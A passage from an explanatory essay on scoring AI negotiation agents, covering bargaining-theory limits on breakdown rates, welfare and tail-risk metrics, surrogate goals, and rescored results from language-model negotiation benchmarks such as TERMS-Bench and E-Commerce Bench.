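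The mediator could try to recover this money through entry fees. But a seller who values the object very highly, or a buyer who values it very little, has little hope of a trade and will refuse to pay much to take part. Ausubel and colleagues show that acceptable fees never cover the shortfall. Any other scheme that keeps both parties honest and arranges every worthwhile sale gives them the same expected gains, apart from a fixed amount, so it has a shortfall too.

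### Missing 44% of the deals but keeping 84% of the gains

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer's value is higher in half of all encounters, and the agents should trade only in those. The available surplus averages 1/6 per encounter. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 per encounter, as much as the entire surplus, to make every worthwhile sale happen.

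Without a subsidy, the agents could use an auction that Chatterjee and Samuelson analyse in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The buyer and seller submit sealed offers. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise there is no sale.

In one equilibrium of this auction, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value b bids 2b/3 + 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.4 therefore asks for about 0.52. If it asked for its true value, it would make a sale 52.5% of the time and gain 0.046 on average. Asking for 0.52 reduces the chance of a sale to 35% but raises the average gain to 0.061, because the sales are at higher prices. The buyer has the same reason to bid less than its true value. A buyer with a value of 0.6 bids about 0.48, which is below the seller's ask, so the two miss a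 deal worth 0.2.

The bid reaches the asking price only if

2b/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2s/3 + 1/4, which means b − s ≥ 1/4.

Sales therefore occur in 9/32 of all encounters. Since a sale is feasible in 16/32, bargaining breaks down in 7/32, or 43.75% of the feasible cases. But the agents miss only the least valuable deals, which would have been worth 0.12 on average, compared with 0.5 for completed deals. They still realise 84% of the possible surplus.

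| Measure | Every worthwhile sale happens | Equilibrium of the auction |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown rate | 0% | 43.75% |
| Average welfare, all encounters | 0.167 | 0.141 |
| CVaR over the worst 5%, all encounters | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR over the worst 50%, all encounters | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR over the worst 5%, feasible encounters only | 0.013 | 0 |

Any sensible limit on breakdowns rules out these agents, yet they score fairly close to perfect on welfare. If the evaluator counts every encounter, their CVaR is the same as that of perfect traders at any tail fraction up to one half. Even perfect traders get zero in half of the encounters, because there is nothing to gain, and these correct refusals fill the tail. If the evaluator counts only feasible encounters, the CVaR values differ, but at a tail fraction of 5% the difference is tiny because the missed deals in the tail were worth so little.

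Changing the bargaining rules would not reduce the breakdown rate. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, with these values, completed sales must be worth at least 1/2 on average under any rules. Sales worth 1/4 or more average exactly 1/2, so adding smaller ones would bring the average below the minimum. Self-interested agents therefore cannot get the breakdown rate below 43.75% in equilibrium. An evaluator can judge agents by how far their breakdown rate exceeds 43.75%, instead of rejecting them all.

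Letting the agents keep talking does not help either. Ausubel and colleagues explain that the results carry over to longer negotiations if both parties discount the future at the same rate, with delay replacing failure. Agents that always agree in the end have a breakdown rate of zero, but they still lose at least 16% of the surplus to delay on average. A breakdown limit would accept these agents and reject those in the auction, even if both achieved the same welfare.

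The auction also requires agents to walk away from deals they know are possible. Once the sealed offers are opened, a bid of 0.48 and an asking price of 0.52 reveal that the buyer's value is 0.6 and the seller's is 0.4. Both agents then have a reason to propose another round. But if they expected a second round, they might make different offers in the first.

### When the guarantee is possible

The theorem doesn't apply if both parties know in advance that a sale is worthwhile. In the pump negotiation, suppose everyone knew that the supplier could never sell elsewhere for more than $80,000 and that the manufacturer could never buy elsewhere for less than $90,000. If both agents always accepted $85,000, bargaining would never break down, and neither agent would need to know the other's exact alternative. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which a sale isn't always worthwhile but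 a fixed price still works. The seller's value is either 1 or 4, and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Selling at 2 whenever both are willing achieves every worthwhile sale. But if the seller's value can lie anywhere from 1 to 4 and the buyer's anywhere from 0 to 3, it is no longer possible to guarantee every worthwhile sale, however unlikely the values in between are.

Other exceptions depend on the parties' preferences, their ownership shares or how many of them there are. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade is possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. According to *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, partners who each own part of a business can always arrange for the partner who values it most to buy it, as long as no partner's share is too large. Ausubel and colleagues cite a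 result for markets with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, where inefficiency shrinks with the square of the number of traders on each side, so doubling that number cuts the inefficiency to about a quarter.

But the breakdown rate can be much higher than 43.75% if the seller knows something that affects the object's value to the buyer. Suppose a used car is always worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller, but only the seller knows its condition. The car's value to the seller is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. At a price of 0.8, only sellers who value their cars at less than 0.8 will sell, and they value them at 0.4 on average. The buyer would therefore pay 0.8 for a car worth 0.6 to them on average. The buyer would also lose on average at any other price, and Ausubel and colleagues show that no other bargaining rules can produce any trade either. Every encounter therefore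 ends in breakdown, even though all of them are feasible.

### One agent with different partners

If both agents in the auction simply offered their true values, they would complete every worthwhile sale. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns agents that pursue their own interests. But the honest agents' success depends on their partners. Call an agent "strategic" if it uses the equilibrium formulas above, except that it never makes an offer that could lose it money. With values between 0 and 1 as before, the average results per encounter are as follows:

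| Agents | Breakdown rate | Honest agent's gain | Strategic agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest agents | 0% | 0.083 each | – |
| One honest, one strategic | 18.75% | 0.052 | 0.107 |
| Two strategic agents | 43.75% | – | 0.070 each |

A breakdown rate of 18.75% could come from an honest agent tested with strategic partners or a strategic agent tested with honest ones. With a limit of 10%, the honest agent passes if up to 53% of its partners are strategic and fails if more are, even though it behaves the same way in both cases. Because breakdown depends on both agents, an evaluator who reports a breakdown rate also has to report the *partner population*, the set of agents used as partners in the test.

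The table also shows why a low breakdown rate may not last in practice. Whichever type of agent the other company uses, each company gains more with a strategic agent. If both choose strategic agents for this reason, each gains 0.070 instead of 0.083.

The platform on which agents meet can also change the results. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that if the platform tries to maximise its own profit from trades between them, sales take place only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. The breakdown rate is then 75%, and half the possible surplus is lost.

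Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a similar dependence among language models. In a test called CoopEval, the same six models played the same games under different rules. In most of the games, each player gains by leaving cooperation to the others. On a scale where universal defection scores 0 and cooperation scores 1, the models averaged 0.072 without a supporting mechanism and 0.801 when they could sign contracts that linked payments to actions. When simulated selection made the more successful models more common, the average fell to 0.021 without a mechanism and rose to 0.999 with contracts. These results suggest that a ranking of agents may not hold on another platform or in another population, although the scores aren't breakdown rates.

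### Disagreement about what is fair

Hidden information is not the only obstacle. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, trained agents that fully knew each other's rewards and still failed to cooperate. Their explanation is that agents can disagree about which of several good agreements is the right one. One of their games repeats the following choice of concert:

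| | Second player chooses Bach | Second player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses Bach | 4 for the first, 1 for the second | 0 for each |
| First player chooses Stravinsky | 0 for each | 2 for each |

Going to Bach together gives the highest total, and going to Stravinsky together is best for the worse-off player. Tossing a shared coin to choose between the two gives the highest product of the players' average gains. An agent can defend any of these outcomes as fair, but if one agent insists on Bach and the other on Stravinsky, both get nothing.

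Their second game is played on a grid with two coins. Both agents benefit from one coin if they step on it together, but one of them benefits more. Only the agent of the same colour can take the other coin. The total reward is highest if the agents always take the shared coin. A more equal division lets the disadvantaged agent sometimes take a coin of its own.

Stastny and colleagues compared these games with two others, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, that have one obvious way to cooperate. They tested agents with the partners they had trained with and with partners trained separately. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the two games with an obvious solution. In the two bargaining games, separately trained agents with the same idea of fairness did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different ideas of fairness did much worse.

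Some of the agents used a form of tit-for-tat, following a policy that maximised a chosen welfare formula and punishing partners that seemed to deviate from it. To make such an agent *norm-adaptive*, Stastny and colleagues gave it a list of acceptable formulas. If the partner seems to be following a different formula from the list, the agent picks again instead of punishing. It still punishes behaviour that fits none of the formulas.

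The table shows how separately trained agents scored in the coin game. The score uses two formulas, the total reward and the total reward minus a penalty for inequality. A score of 1 means the outcome is the best possible under at least one of them, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

| First agent accepts | Second agent: total only | Second agent: equality only | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
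| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

If the first agent accepts only the total and the second accepts only equality, the score is 0.12. It rises to 0.91 if the first agent becomes flexible, and to 0.69 if the second does. But if the two inflexible agents swap formulas, they score 0.92, probably because the game favours one player. When the disadvantaged agent takes a coin to make the outcome more equal, a partner that cares only about the total may treat this as cheating and punish it, as Stastny and colleagues observed. A disadvantaged agent that cares only about the total has no reason to take the coin. An evaluator who tested only one arrangement could therefore rate this pair of formulas as very poor or nearly perfect, depending on which agent had which formula.

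However, an agent that accepts either formula will end up following the equality formula with a partner that accepts only that one. This gives partners a reason to be inflexible, and if all agents respond this way, bargaining can break down again.

Stastny and colleagues also derive a bound on what inflexible agents can achieve. In the concert game, suppose that agreements to go to Bach or to Stravinsky are both stable, meaning that neither player gains by departing from the agreement while the other keeps to it. If the first player insists on Bach against a partner committed to Stravinsky, it can't get more than 2 on average, because otherwise it would gain by breaking an agreement to go to Stravinsky. For the same reason, the second player can't get more than 1 by insisting on Stravinsky against a partner committed to Bach. If both insist, they therefore get at most 3 between them, compared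 with 5 at Bach or 4 at Stravinsky. They can do better only if one rewards the other for insisting, which makes the player giving the reward exploitable.

An agent that accepts anything is the extreme case of this flexibility, and it easily meets a limit on breakdowns. A second test would measure how much of the surplus the agent can keep for its owner when its partner is trained to take as much as possible from it.

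### Making a breakdown cheaper

Even if some breakdowns are unavoidable, developers can try to make them less harmful. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes what the agents do so that every party ends up at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however the original bargaining would have turned out. For example, the agents could negotiate as they normally would, but replace a destructive fight with something milder if they fail to agree. Developers don't have to predict who would have won or decide which agreement is fair.

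One way to achieve this is a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that draws threats away from what the agent's owner cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of burning money. Suppose an extortionist demands $10,000 from a company and threatens to spend $1,000 on an attack that would cause $50,000 of damage. The company gives its agent a second goal, to prevent the extortionist from burning $1,000 of its own money, and the agent treats this as seriously as preventing the attack. The extortionist can then threaten to burn the money instead. Its chance of being paid is the same, and carrying out the threat costs it no more. If the agent refuses to pay, the company suffers no damage.

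The agent has to respond to both threats in the same way. If it cared less about the burnt money than about an attack, the extortionist would go back to threatening one. If it cared more, it would give in more often than before.

The game of Chicken from the discussion of tail-risk training shows what happens if agents respond to the lower cost. The first row of the table recalls the earlier result, and in the other two a milder kind of fight leaves each owner at −1:

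| Situation | Agents that hold firm | Encounters that end in a fight | Average payoff | CVaR over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fight leaves each side at −5 | 30% | 9% | 2 | −5 |
| A fight leaves each side at −1, agents bargain as before | 30% | 9% | 2.36 | −1 |
| A fight leaves each side at −1, agents become bolder | 50% | 25% | 2 | −1 |

If the agents still bargain as though a fight would give them a payoff of −5, their owners gain 0.36 on average. If the agents take the milder fights into account, more of them hold firm, until holding firm is again no better than giving way. Giving way always earns 2, so the average payoff returns to 2 and the gain disappears.

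Average welfare and CVaR both improve with the successful change in the second row. A limit on the frequency of fights doesn't register the change, because the frequency is still 9%. In the third row, fights are almost three times as common as in the second, but CVaR is the same, so the frequency shows a problem that CVaR doesn't.

The choice of rule also matters for P, the invented agent that earned the most from its agreements but fought in 2% of encounters. If its fights left the parties at −20 instead of −90, P's average welfare would rise from 8.0 to 9.4, the highest of the original four agents, and its CVaR over the worst 5% would improve from −30 to −2. A limit of 0.5% on the breakdown rate would still reject P, so its developer would get no credit for making the fights less harmful. A limit on expected loss would reflect the improvement.

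Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make language-model agents react to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats. They compared four methods based on prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding, which is software around a model that controls how it handles a task. Scaffolding worked best, and fine-tuning also did better than simple prompts. An evaluator needs to compare such an agent's responses to the two kinds of threat to check whether it would make breakdowns less harmful without changing how it bargains.

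## How do current language models rank when their negotiations are rescored?

P, Q, R and S are invented agents, so their results cannot show how much the choice of rule matters among real language models. Measuring that requires separate figures for how often an agent fails and how much it earns when it succeeds. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives both figures for 13 models on *TERMS-Bench*, its price-negotiation test from May 2026. A strict enough limit on breakdowns, or a high enough penalty for them, changes which of the 13 ranks first.

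### A counterpart with fixed rules

In each encounter, the agent is the buyer or the seller of a single item. It exchanges price offers and written messages with a counterpart for up to ten rounds. The agent is given its own price limit but not the counterpart's.

The counterpart is a program that follows fixed rules with some randomness. Its price limit, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) are hidden. A language model puts the program's decisions into words but does not influence its prices. The program has six versions, which differ in how strongly they react to the agent's recent offers and how much their messages reveal. One version bargains hard, and another makes erratic offers.

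In many earlier tests, two language models negotiated with each other, so either could have caused a poor result. On this benchmark, every agent faces the same counterpart in the same 1,800 encounters, with the same hidden settings and random draws, so differences in the results come from the agents. A deal is possible in 1,200 of the encounters and impossible in the other 600.

The main score, *surplus efficiency*, is the average share of the available surplus that an agent gains across the 1,200 feasible encounters, counting a breakdown as zero. It equals the agreement rate multiplied by the agent's average share when it agrees. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed in 99.3% of feasible encounters and kept an average of 69.9% of the surplus in those deals, so its score is 0.993 × 0.699 = 0.694. GLM-5.1 kept 72.1%, more than any other model, but it agreed in only 95.1% of feasible encounters and scored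 0.686.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Share kept per agreement | Surplus efficiency | Left to the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 | 0.299 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 | 0.265 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.672 | 0.660 | 0.322 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 99.8% | 0.641 | 0.640 | 0.358 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.641 | 0.639 | 0.358 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 0.633 | 0.618 | 0.357 |
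| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 | 0.386 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 0.614 | 0.604 | 0.378 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.606 | 0.601 | 0.390 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 97.1% | 0.614 | 0.597 | 0.374 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.531 | 0.463 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.477 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 | 0.333 |
| Fixed 30% rule | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0.612 |

The last row is a simple formula that Zhang and colleagues included for comparison. The last column, the agreement rate minus the agent's surplus efficiency, is not in their paper.

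### Three possible winners

*TERMS-Bench* deliberately has no composite score, which leaves readers to decide how to weigh a high agreement rate against a high surplus. Zhang and colleagues do not report the rankings in this section, which are calculated from their published averages.

Ranked by surplus efficiency alone, the top three models are Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.7, in that order. If the evaluator first requires an agreement rate of at least 99%, GLM-5.1, Opus 4.7, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GPT-4o-mini drop out. Opus 4.6 stays first, and Gemma moves up to second.

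A floor of 99.5% also excludes Opus 4.6 and puts Gemma first. The only other models that meet this floor are Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao, and Gemini's surplus is practically the same as Gemma's. But it is far from certain that Opus 4.6's true agreement rate is below 99.5%. It had about eight breakdowns in 1,200 encounters, and the floor allows six. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of agreement rates reasonably consistent with the test results, runs from 98.8% to 99.8%.

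The penalty λ is now in units of the surplus available in an encounter, so at λ = 1 an agent's penalty for a breakdown is the entire surplus, on top of the gain it missed.

| Penalty λ | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.1 | Gemma | Doubao | Fixed 30% rule | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.694 | 0.686 | 0.640 | 0.522 | 0.387 | Opus 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.659 | 0.441 | 0.630 | 0.517 | 0.382 | Opus 4.6 |
| 50 | 0.344 | −1.764 | 0.540 | 0.472 | 0.337 | Gemma |
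| 200 | −0.706 | −9.114 | 0.240 | 0.322 | 0.187 | Doubao |

Opus 4.6 ranks first when the breakdown penalty λ is below about 11. Gemma earns 0.054 less surplus per encounter than Opus 4.6, but its negotiations break down 0.5 percentage points less often, so the two tie at λ = 0.054/0.005 = 10.8. Gemma then ranks first until λ reaches about 118, and Doubao ranks first at any higher penalty. No other model can rank first at any penalty, or under any agreement-rate floor that one of these three meets, because each of the others has both a lower surplus and a lower agreement rate than one of the three.

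Breakdowns on the benchmark are harmless, so the correct penalty is zero. Even fairly destructive breakdowns would not change which model ranks first. In the pump negotiation, a court case cost each company $200,000, and the available surplus was $30,000. If every breakdown ended in such a case, λ would be 6.7 for a company that counts only its own losses, and the company should still choose Opus 4.6. Gemma becomes the better choice only if a breakdown costs the company more than about ten times the available surplus.

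The threshold of 118 is much less reliable than the threshold of 11. The published rates imply that Doubao broke down once in 1,200 encounters and Gemma probably twice. Using these counts instead of the rounded percentages raises the threshold to about 142. If Doubao had broken down one more time, it would have tied with Gemma on agreement and would not have been selected at any penalty.

### The worst encounters

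Calculating CVaR requires individual outcomes, but averages give an upper bound. GLM-5.1's negotiations broke down in 4.9% of feasible encounters, so its worst 5% consists almost entirely of zeros. Even if the remaining deals in that tail were as good as its average deal, its CVaR would be only 0.014. The same calculation gives a maximum of 0.601 for Opus 4.6, whose actual value depends on how poor its worst deals were. GLM-5.1 would therefore probably rank near the bottom on CVaR, although its average surplus is the second highest.

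Zhang and colleagues graded the difficulty of each feasible encounter before it began. The grade rises if the range of acceptable prices is narrow, if the agent is under more time pressure than its counterpart, or if the counterpart is aggressive. Surplus efficiency fell from 0.78 in the easiest fifth of encounters to 0.45 in the hardest fifth for Opus 4.6, and from 0.79 to 0.40 for GLM-5.1.

The order also changed on the hardest fifth. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 0.51 and Gemma second with 0.48, while Opus 4.6 dropped to fifth and GLM-5.1 fell seven places. Doubao, the only other model that meets the 99.5% floor, rose from twelfth to seventh. At least for these models, a very high agreement rate went with relatively good results in difficult talks.

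Scoring agents on the hardest fifth of encounters differs from CVaR because it selects encounters by their starting conditions rather than their outcomes. CVaR would include an easy negotiation that an agent ruined by its own mistakes and leave out a hard one that went well. The hardest fifth also contains the same cases for every agent, while the CVaR tail consists of different encounters for each one.

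A run of poor results can also do more damage than one would expect from the average. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues gave an agent $100 and had it buy goods for resale in a session of 50 consecutive negotiations. The agent paid a fixed operating cost for each negotiation and another for each round of talks, and it went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Seven models each played four sessions.

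Five models stayed solvent in all four sessions and finished with between $380 and $443 on average. Grok 4.20 went bankrupt once and averaged $110. Its surplus efficiency in the main test was almost the same as that of GPT-5.5, one of the five solvent models (0.601 against 0.606), so the main score alone would not have predicted the difference between them. But one bankruptcy in four sessions could easily be bad luck, so the result is better evidence that bankruptcy should be measured separately than that Grok is a risky agent.

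### The counterpart's share

The main weakness of this rescoring is that surplus efficiency counts only the agent's own gain. In a negotiation only about price, the total surplus is the same at any price. Opus 4.6 keeps 0.694 of the surplus on average and leaves 0.299 to the counterpart, for a total of 0.993. Doubao keeps 0.522 and leaves 0.477, for a total of 0.999. Opus 4.6's lead over Doubao therefore comes entirely from leaving the counterpart less, and the agent and counterpart together gain very slightly less than they do with Doubao.

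In a pure price negotiation with harmless breakdowns, if the evaluator scores joint welfare as the sum of the two shares, a deal scores 1 and a breakdown scores 0, so the average score is the agreement rate. A limit on breakdowns, a penalty and CVaR then all rank the agents in the same order, apart from ties. CVaR gives this order because it equals 1 − p/α, where p is the breakdown rate and α is the tail fraction, or zero if p exceeds α. The rules could rank P, Q, R and S differently because those agents' deals differed in total value and their breakdowns differed in harm.

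Doubao ties for first with the fixed 30% rule under every scoring method. Each offer from this rule concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its own price limit, so after five such steps it has conceded 83% of the original distance. The rule cannot interpret anything the counterpart writes, yet it reached agreement in 99.9% of feasible encounters. A version that concedes only 1% per offer still reached agreement in 92.2%, which suggests that the simulated counterpart makes most of the concessions when the other side concedes little. An agreement rate above 90% is therefore easy to reach on this benchmark, and the same agents might fail to agree more often with a partner that concedes less.

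The product of the two average gains, which favours an even split, gives another ranking. Doubao leads with 0.249, just below the maximum of 0.25. GPT-5.4 comes second, and the fixed 30% rule would be third. Opus 4.6 is eleventh of the 13 models because it leaves little to the other side. The same 1,800 encounters can produce very different rankings, depending on whether the evaluator is choosing an agent for one company or judging what agents do for everyone who has to deal with them.

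Surplus efficiency also doesn't account for the size of the stakes, because it averages shares: missing a deal worth $1 counts as much as missing one worth $50. An evaluator who cares about money would have to weight each encounter by its surplus, which could change the ranking again if some models mainly miss small deals.

### Refusing the right deals

If an evaluator pooled the 600 infeasible encounters with the 1,200 feasible ones, an agent that always made the right decision would have an agreement rate of only 67%, while an agent that accepted every offer could score 100%. Requiring a pooled rate of at least 99% would therefore rule out the first agent and allow the second.

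Zhang and colleagues therefore report a separate *false agreement rate*, the share of infeasible encounters that end in a deal. The simulated counterpart never agrees to a price beyond its own limit, so any deal in these encounters must cost the agent money. Twelve of the 13 models never made such a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one.

A rate of zero does not prove good judgement, however. GPT-4o-mini also had a rate of zero, but it failed to agree in 48% of feasible encounters, so it may have been slow to agree to anything. An evaluator has to read the two rates together. In a version of the test that measured profit in dollars, GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of scenarios, and 32.6% of the deals it closed lost money.

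An agent may also avoid a bad deal only because the other side leaves first or time runs out. To find such cases, Zhang and colleagues record who ended the talks. They also count encounters in which an agent broke a hard rule, for example by offering a price beyond its own limit. GLM-5.1 broke a hard rule in 1.33% of all encounters and Qwen3.6-Plus in 2.06%. GLM-5.1 bargained firmly when a deal was possible but made offers beyond its limit when no deal was possible. A more flexible counterpart might have accepted some of those offers, which would have raised GLM-5.1's false agreement rate above zero.

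In the test scored in dollars, the number of deals was again a poor guide to profit. Opus 4.6 and the best fixed rule walked away equally often in 192 scenarios, but Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 and the rule earned $48,776. Opus 4.6 missed 29% of the profit it could have made, compared with 50% for the rule and 80% for GPT-4o-mini.

The ranking by surplus is fairly stable when the prices change. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test for 11 of the models using price histories for 831 products sold on Amazon. Relative to the prices an agent could name, the range of acceptable prices was roughly a tenth as wide as before. Opus 4.6 stayed on top, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. None of the 11 models agreed to a deal in an infeasible encounter. But the counterpart followed the same rules as before, so the second test does not show how the models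 would rank with other partners.

### Contracts that can waste value

The negotiations that Liang and Xu studied are closer to a case where the scoring rules can give different results for joint welfare. A buyer and a seller negotiate both a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knows how strong demand is. A deal for the wrong quantity wastes part of the surplus, so two pairs of agents with the same agreement rate can create very different total surpluses.

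Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They told the agents the rules, the payoffs and the odds of strong demand, but not what to offer or how to interpret the other side's moves. To measure the models' own competence, they also left out the approval steps and cost checks that companies usually add to such systems.

The overall agreement rate of 98.9% overstates how well the models negotiate, because it counts loss-making contracts as successes. The weakest tier accepted such contracts in 19.2% of its negotiations. The sum of the two parties' gains may also hide these losses, because one side's loss can be the other side's profit. To detect them, the evaluator has to require that each party does at least as well as it would without a deal.

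Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for agents built on weaker models. The check would also keep loss-making contracts from inflating the agreement rate. If it blocked all of these contracts and the agents didn't replace them, the weakest tier's agreement rate would fall by about 19 percentage points.

The strongest tier of models realised 98.9% of the greatest possible surplus and the weakest realised 91.0%, but the strongest took longer, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75. Which tier creates more welfare therefore depends on how much value each extra round destroys. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the two tiers would create equal surplus if that loss were about 15% of the remaining value. If it were higher, the weakest tier would create more total surplus despite its poorer contracts.

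An agent's share of the surplus depended heavily on its partner. When two copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Against the other companies' best models, Gemini got 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Qwen got only 27% as a seller. So a model that looks average in one role may be a poor choice for the other.

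When Liang and Xu removed the written messages and let the agents exchange only numbers, the buyer's share for GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. An evaluator who tests agents with chat could therefore misjudge how they will perform on a platform that accepts only numbers.

### A year of business

*E-Commerce Bench* tests 18 models, including some released since the May 2026 tests, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. It adapts the counterpart from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. An agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online shops for a simulated year. It has to find products, bargain with suppliers, set prices and pay its bills. The simulation uses data from Alibaba's shopping platforms and contains 6,886 products and 576 suppliers.

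In this simulation, drawing out a negotiation leaves the agent less time for other work. A working day has 600 minutes and each message to suppliers takes 30, so an agent that sends 20 messages has no time left for anything else. The agent can write to ten suppliers at once in the same 30 minutes, so a failed negotiation can also do less harm than in a test with a single partner.

GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most by a wide margin, finishing with an average of ¥1,431,425, but it ranked 16th of the 18 models at avoiding fraud, which matters because roughly a quarter of the suppliers are fraudulent. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at bargaining and avoiding fraud but only average in profit. An evaluator who first required a good record on fraud would exclude GPT-5.6 Sol among the first models, while one who used average wealth would choose it, because its gains elsewhere more than covered any losses to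 dishonest suppliers.

Refusing a fraudulent supplier takes a different skill from refusing a bad price. The supplier's offer may be well within the agent's price limit, so it would pass a profit check based on the supplier's promises. The agent has to judge whether the goods will arrive as described, and a test whose only counterpart is honest cannot measure this.

Four of the 18 models went bankrupt in at least one of their five runs. The benchmark's main score includes the bankrupt runs in the average, so a few very good runs can make up for a bankrupt one. A limit on bankruptcies would remove these models from the comparison, or at least place them behind the others. With only five runs per model, though, a model that never went bankrupt may just have been lucky.

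The benchmark's developers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max-Preview came first among open-weight models, with ¥416,252. They have published their code, so others can check the result. The counterpart's prices and decisions also follow fixed rules, which removes one obvious source of bias. In 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of learning to push the price down during the year.

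### Many rejections and the highest surplus

Bargaining can succeed even when players reject many offers. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people with language models and with *Bayesian agents*, programs that estimate the other players' preferences and revise the estimate after every response. In the game, three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each of the other colours. The players take turns proposing a trade until each has made three proposals. If both of the others accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade.

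Here the trades differ in total value because players value the chips differently. The researchers measured how much of the maximum total gain each group achieved. People played only with people, and each model played only with copies of itself.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
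| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The Bayesian agents achieved the highest total welfare with aggressive proposals that the others often rejected. They lost a turn with each rejection, but the game continued and they learned from the response. An evaluator who counted each rejected proposal as a breakdown would mark down the group that created the most welfare.

GPT-4o and the human players created similar totals in very different ways. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered. GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, and copies of itself readily accepted. In the game with three colours, GPT-4o gained an average of $0.44 from each successful trade it proposed, compared with $1.21 for people and $3.17 for Bayesian agents. GPT-4o also tended to give away chips early that it could have used for a better trade later. Prompting the model to draft several proposals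 and choose among them raised its share of the possible total only from 62% to 64%.

These models date from 2024, and the newer ones on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark can clearly bargain harder, so the comparison is useful mainly for its method. Scores based on total gain would not distinguish GPT-4o from the human players, but GPT-4o may, like the models in *Welfare Diplomacy*, do well only among copies of itself.

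The same caution applies to the Bayesian agents. They make demanding offers but accept any trade that leaves them better off, however lopsided. This combination works well in a group where everyone behaves the same way. Qian and colleagues did not test mixed groups, and a Bayesian agent that played with people might complete far fewer trades, because many people reject offers they consider unfair even if accepting would earn them something.

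## How many trials does it take to show that breakdown is rare?

Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro broke down once in the 1,200 feasible encounters of *TERMS-Bench*, a rate of 0.08%. But an agent with a true rate of 0.4% would break down at most once in that many encounters about 5% of the time, so an evaluator can claim with 95% confidence only that Doubao's rate is below about 0.4%. Showing that breakdowns are rarer than that takes thousands of encounters, and measuring an agent's worst outcomes can take even more.

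### A run without a breakdown

The simplest test requires an agent to complete a fixed number of feasible encounters without a single breakdown. If the agent breaks down with probability p and the encounters are independent, it gets through n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a limit of δ, the evaluator chooses n so that an agent at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − δ).

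A limit of 0.5% requires 598 clean trials. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the required number is approximately 3/δ, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the same formula in reverse to find the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record.

The test protects against accepting bad agents, but it also rejects many good ones:

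| Limit to be shown | Clean trials needed | Agent with a true rate of 0.4% passes | 0.1% passes | 0.01% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 598 | 9% | 55% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | almost never | 5% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | almost never | almost never | 5% |

The invented agent S breaks down in 0.4% of encounters, which meets the 0.5% limit, but it would fail this test 91% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, an agent would need a breakdown rate of about 0.018%, or one in 5,700 encounters.

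Allowing one breakdown hardly helps. The test then needs 947 trials to give the same protection, and S passes 11% of the time. To give S an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator would have to run roughly 29,000 trials and allow more than a hundred breakdowns, because S's breakdown rate of 0.4% is so close to the 0.5% limit.

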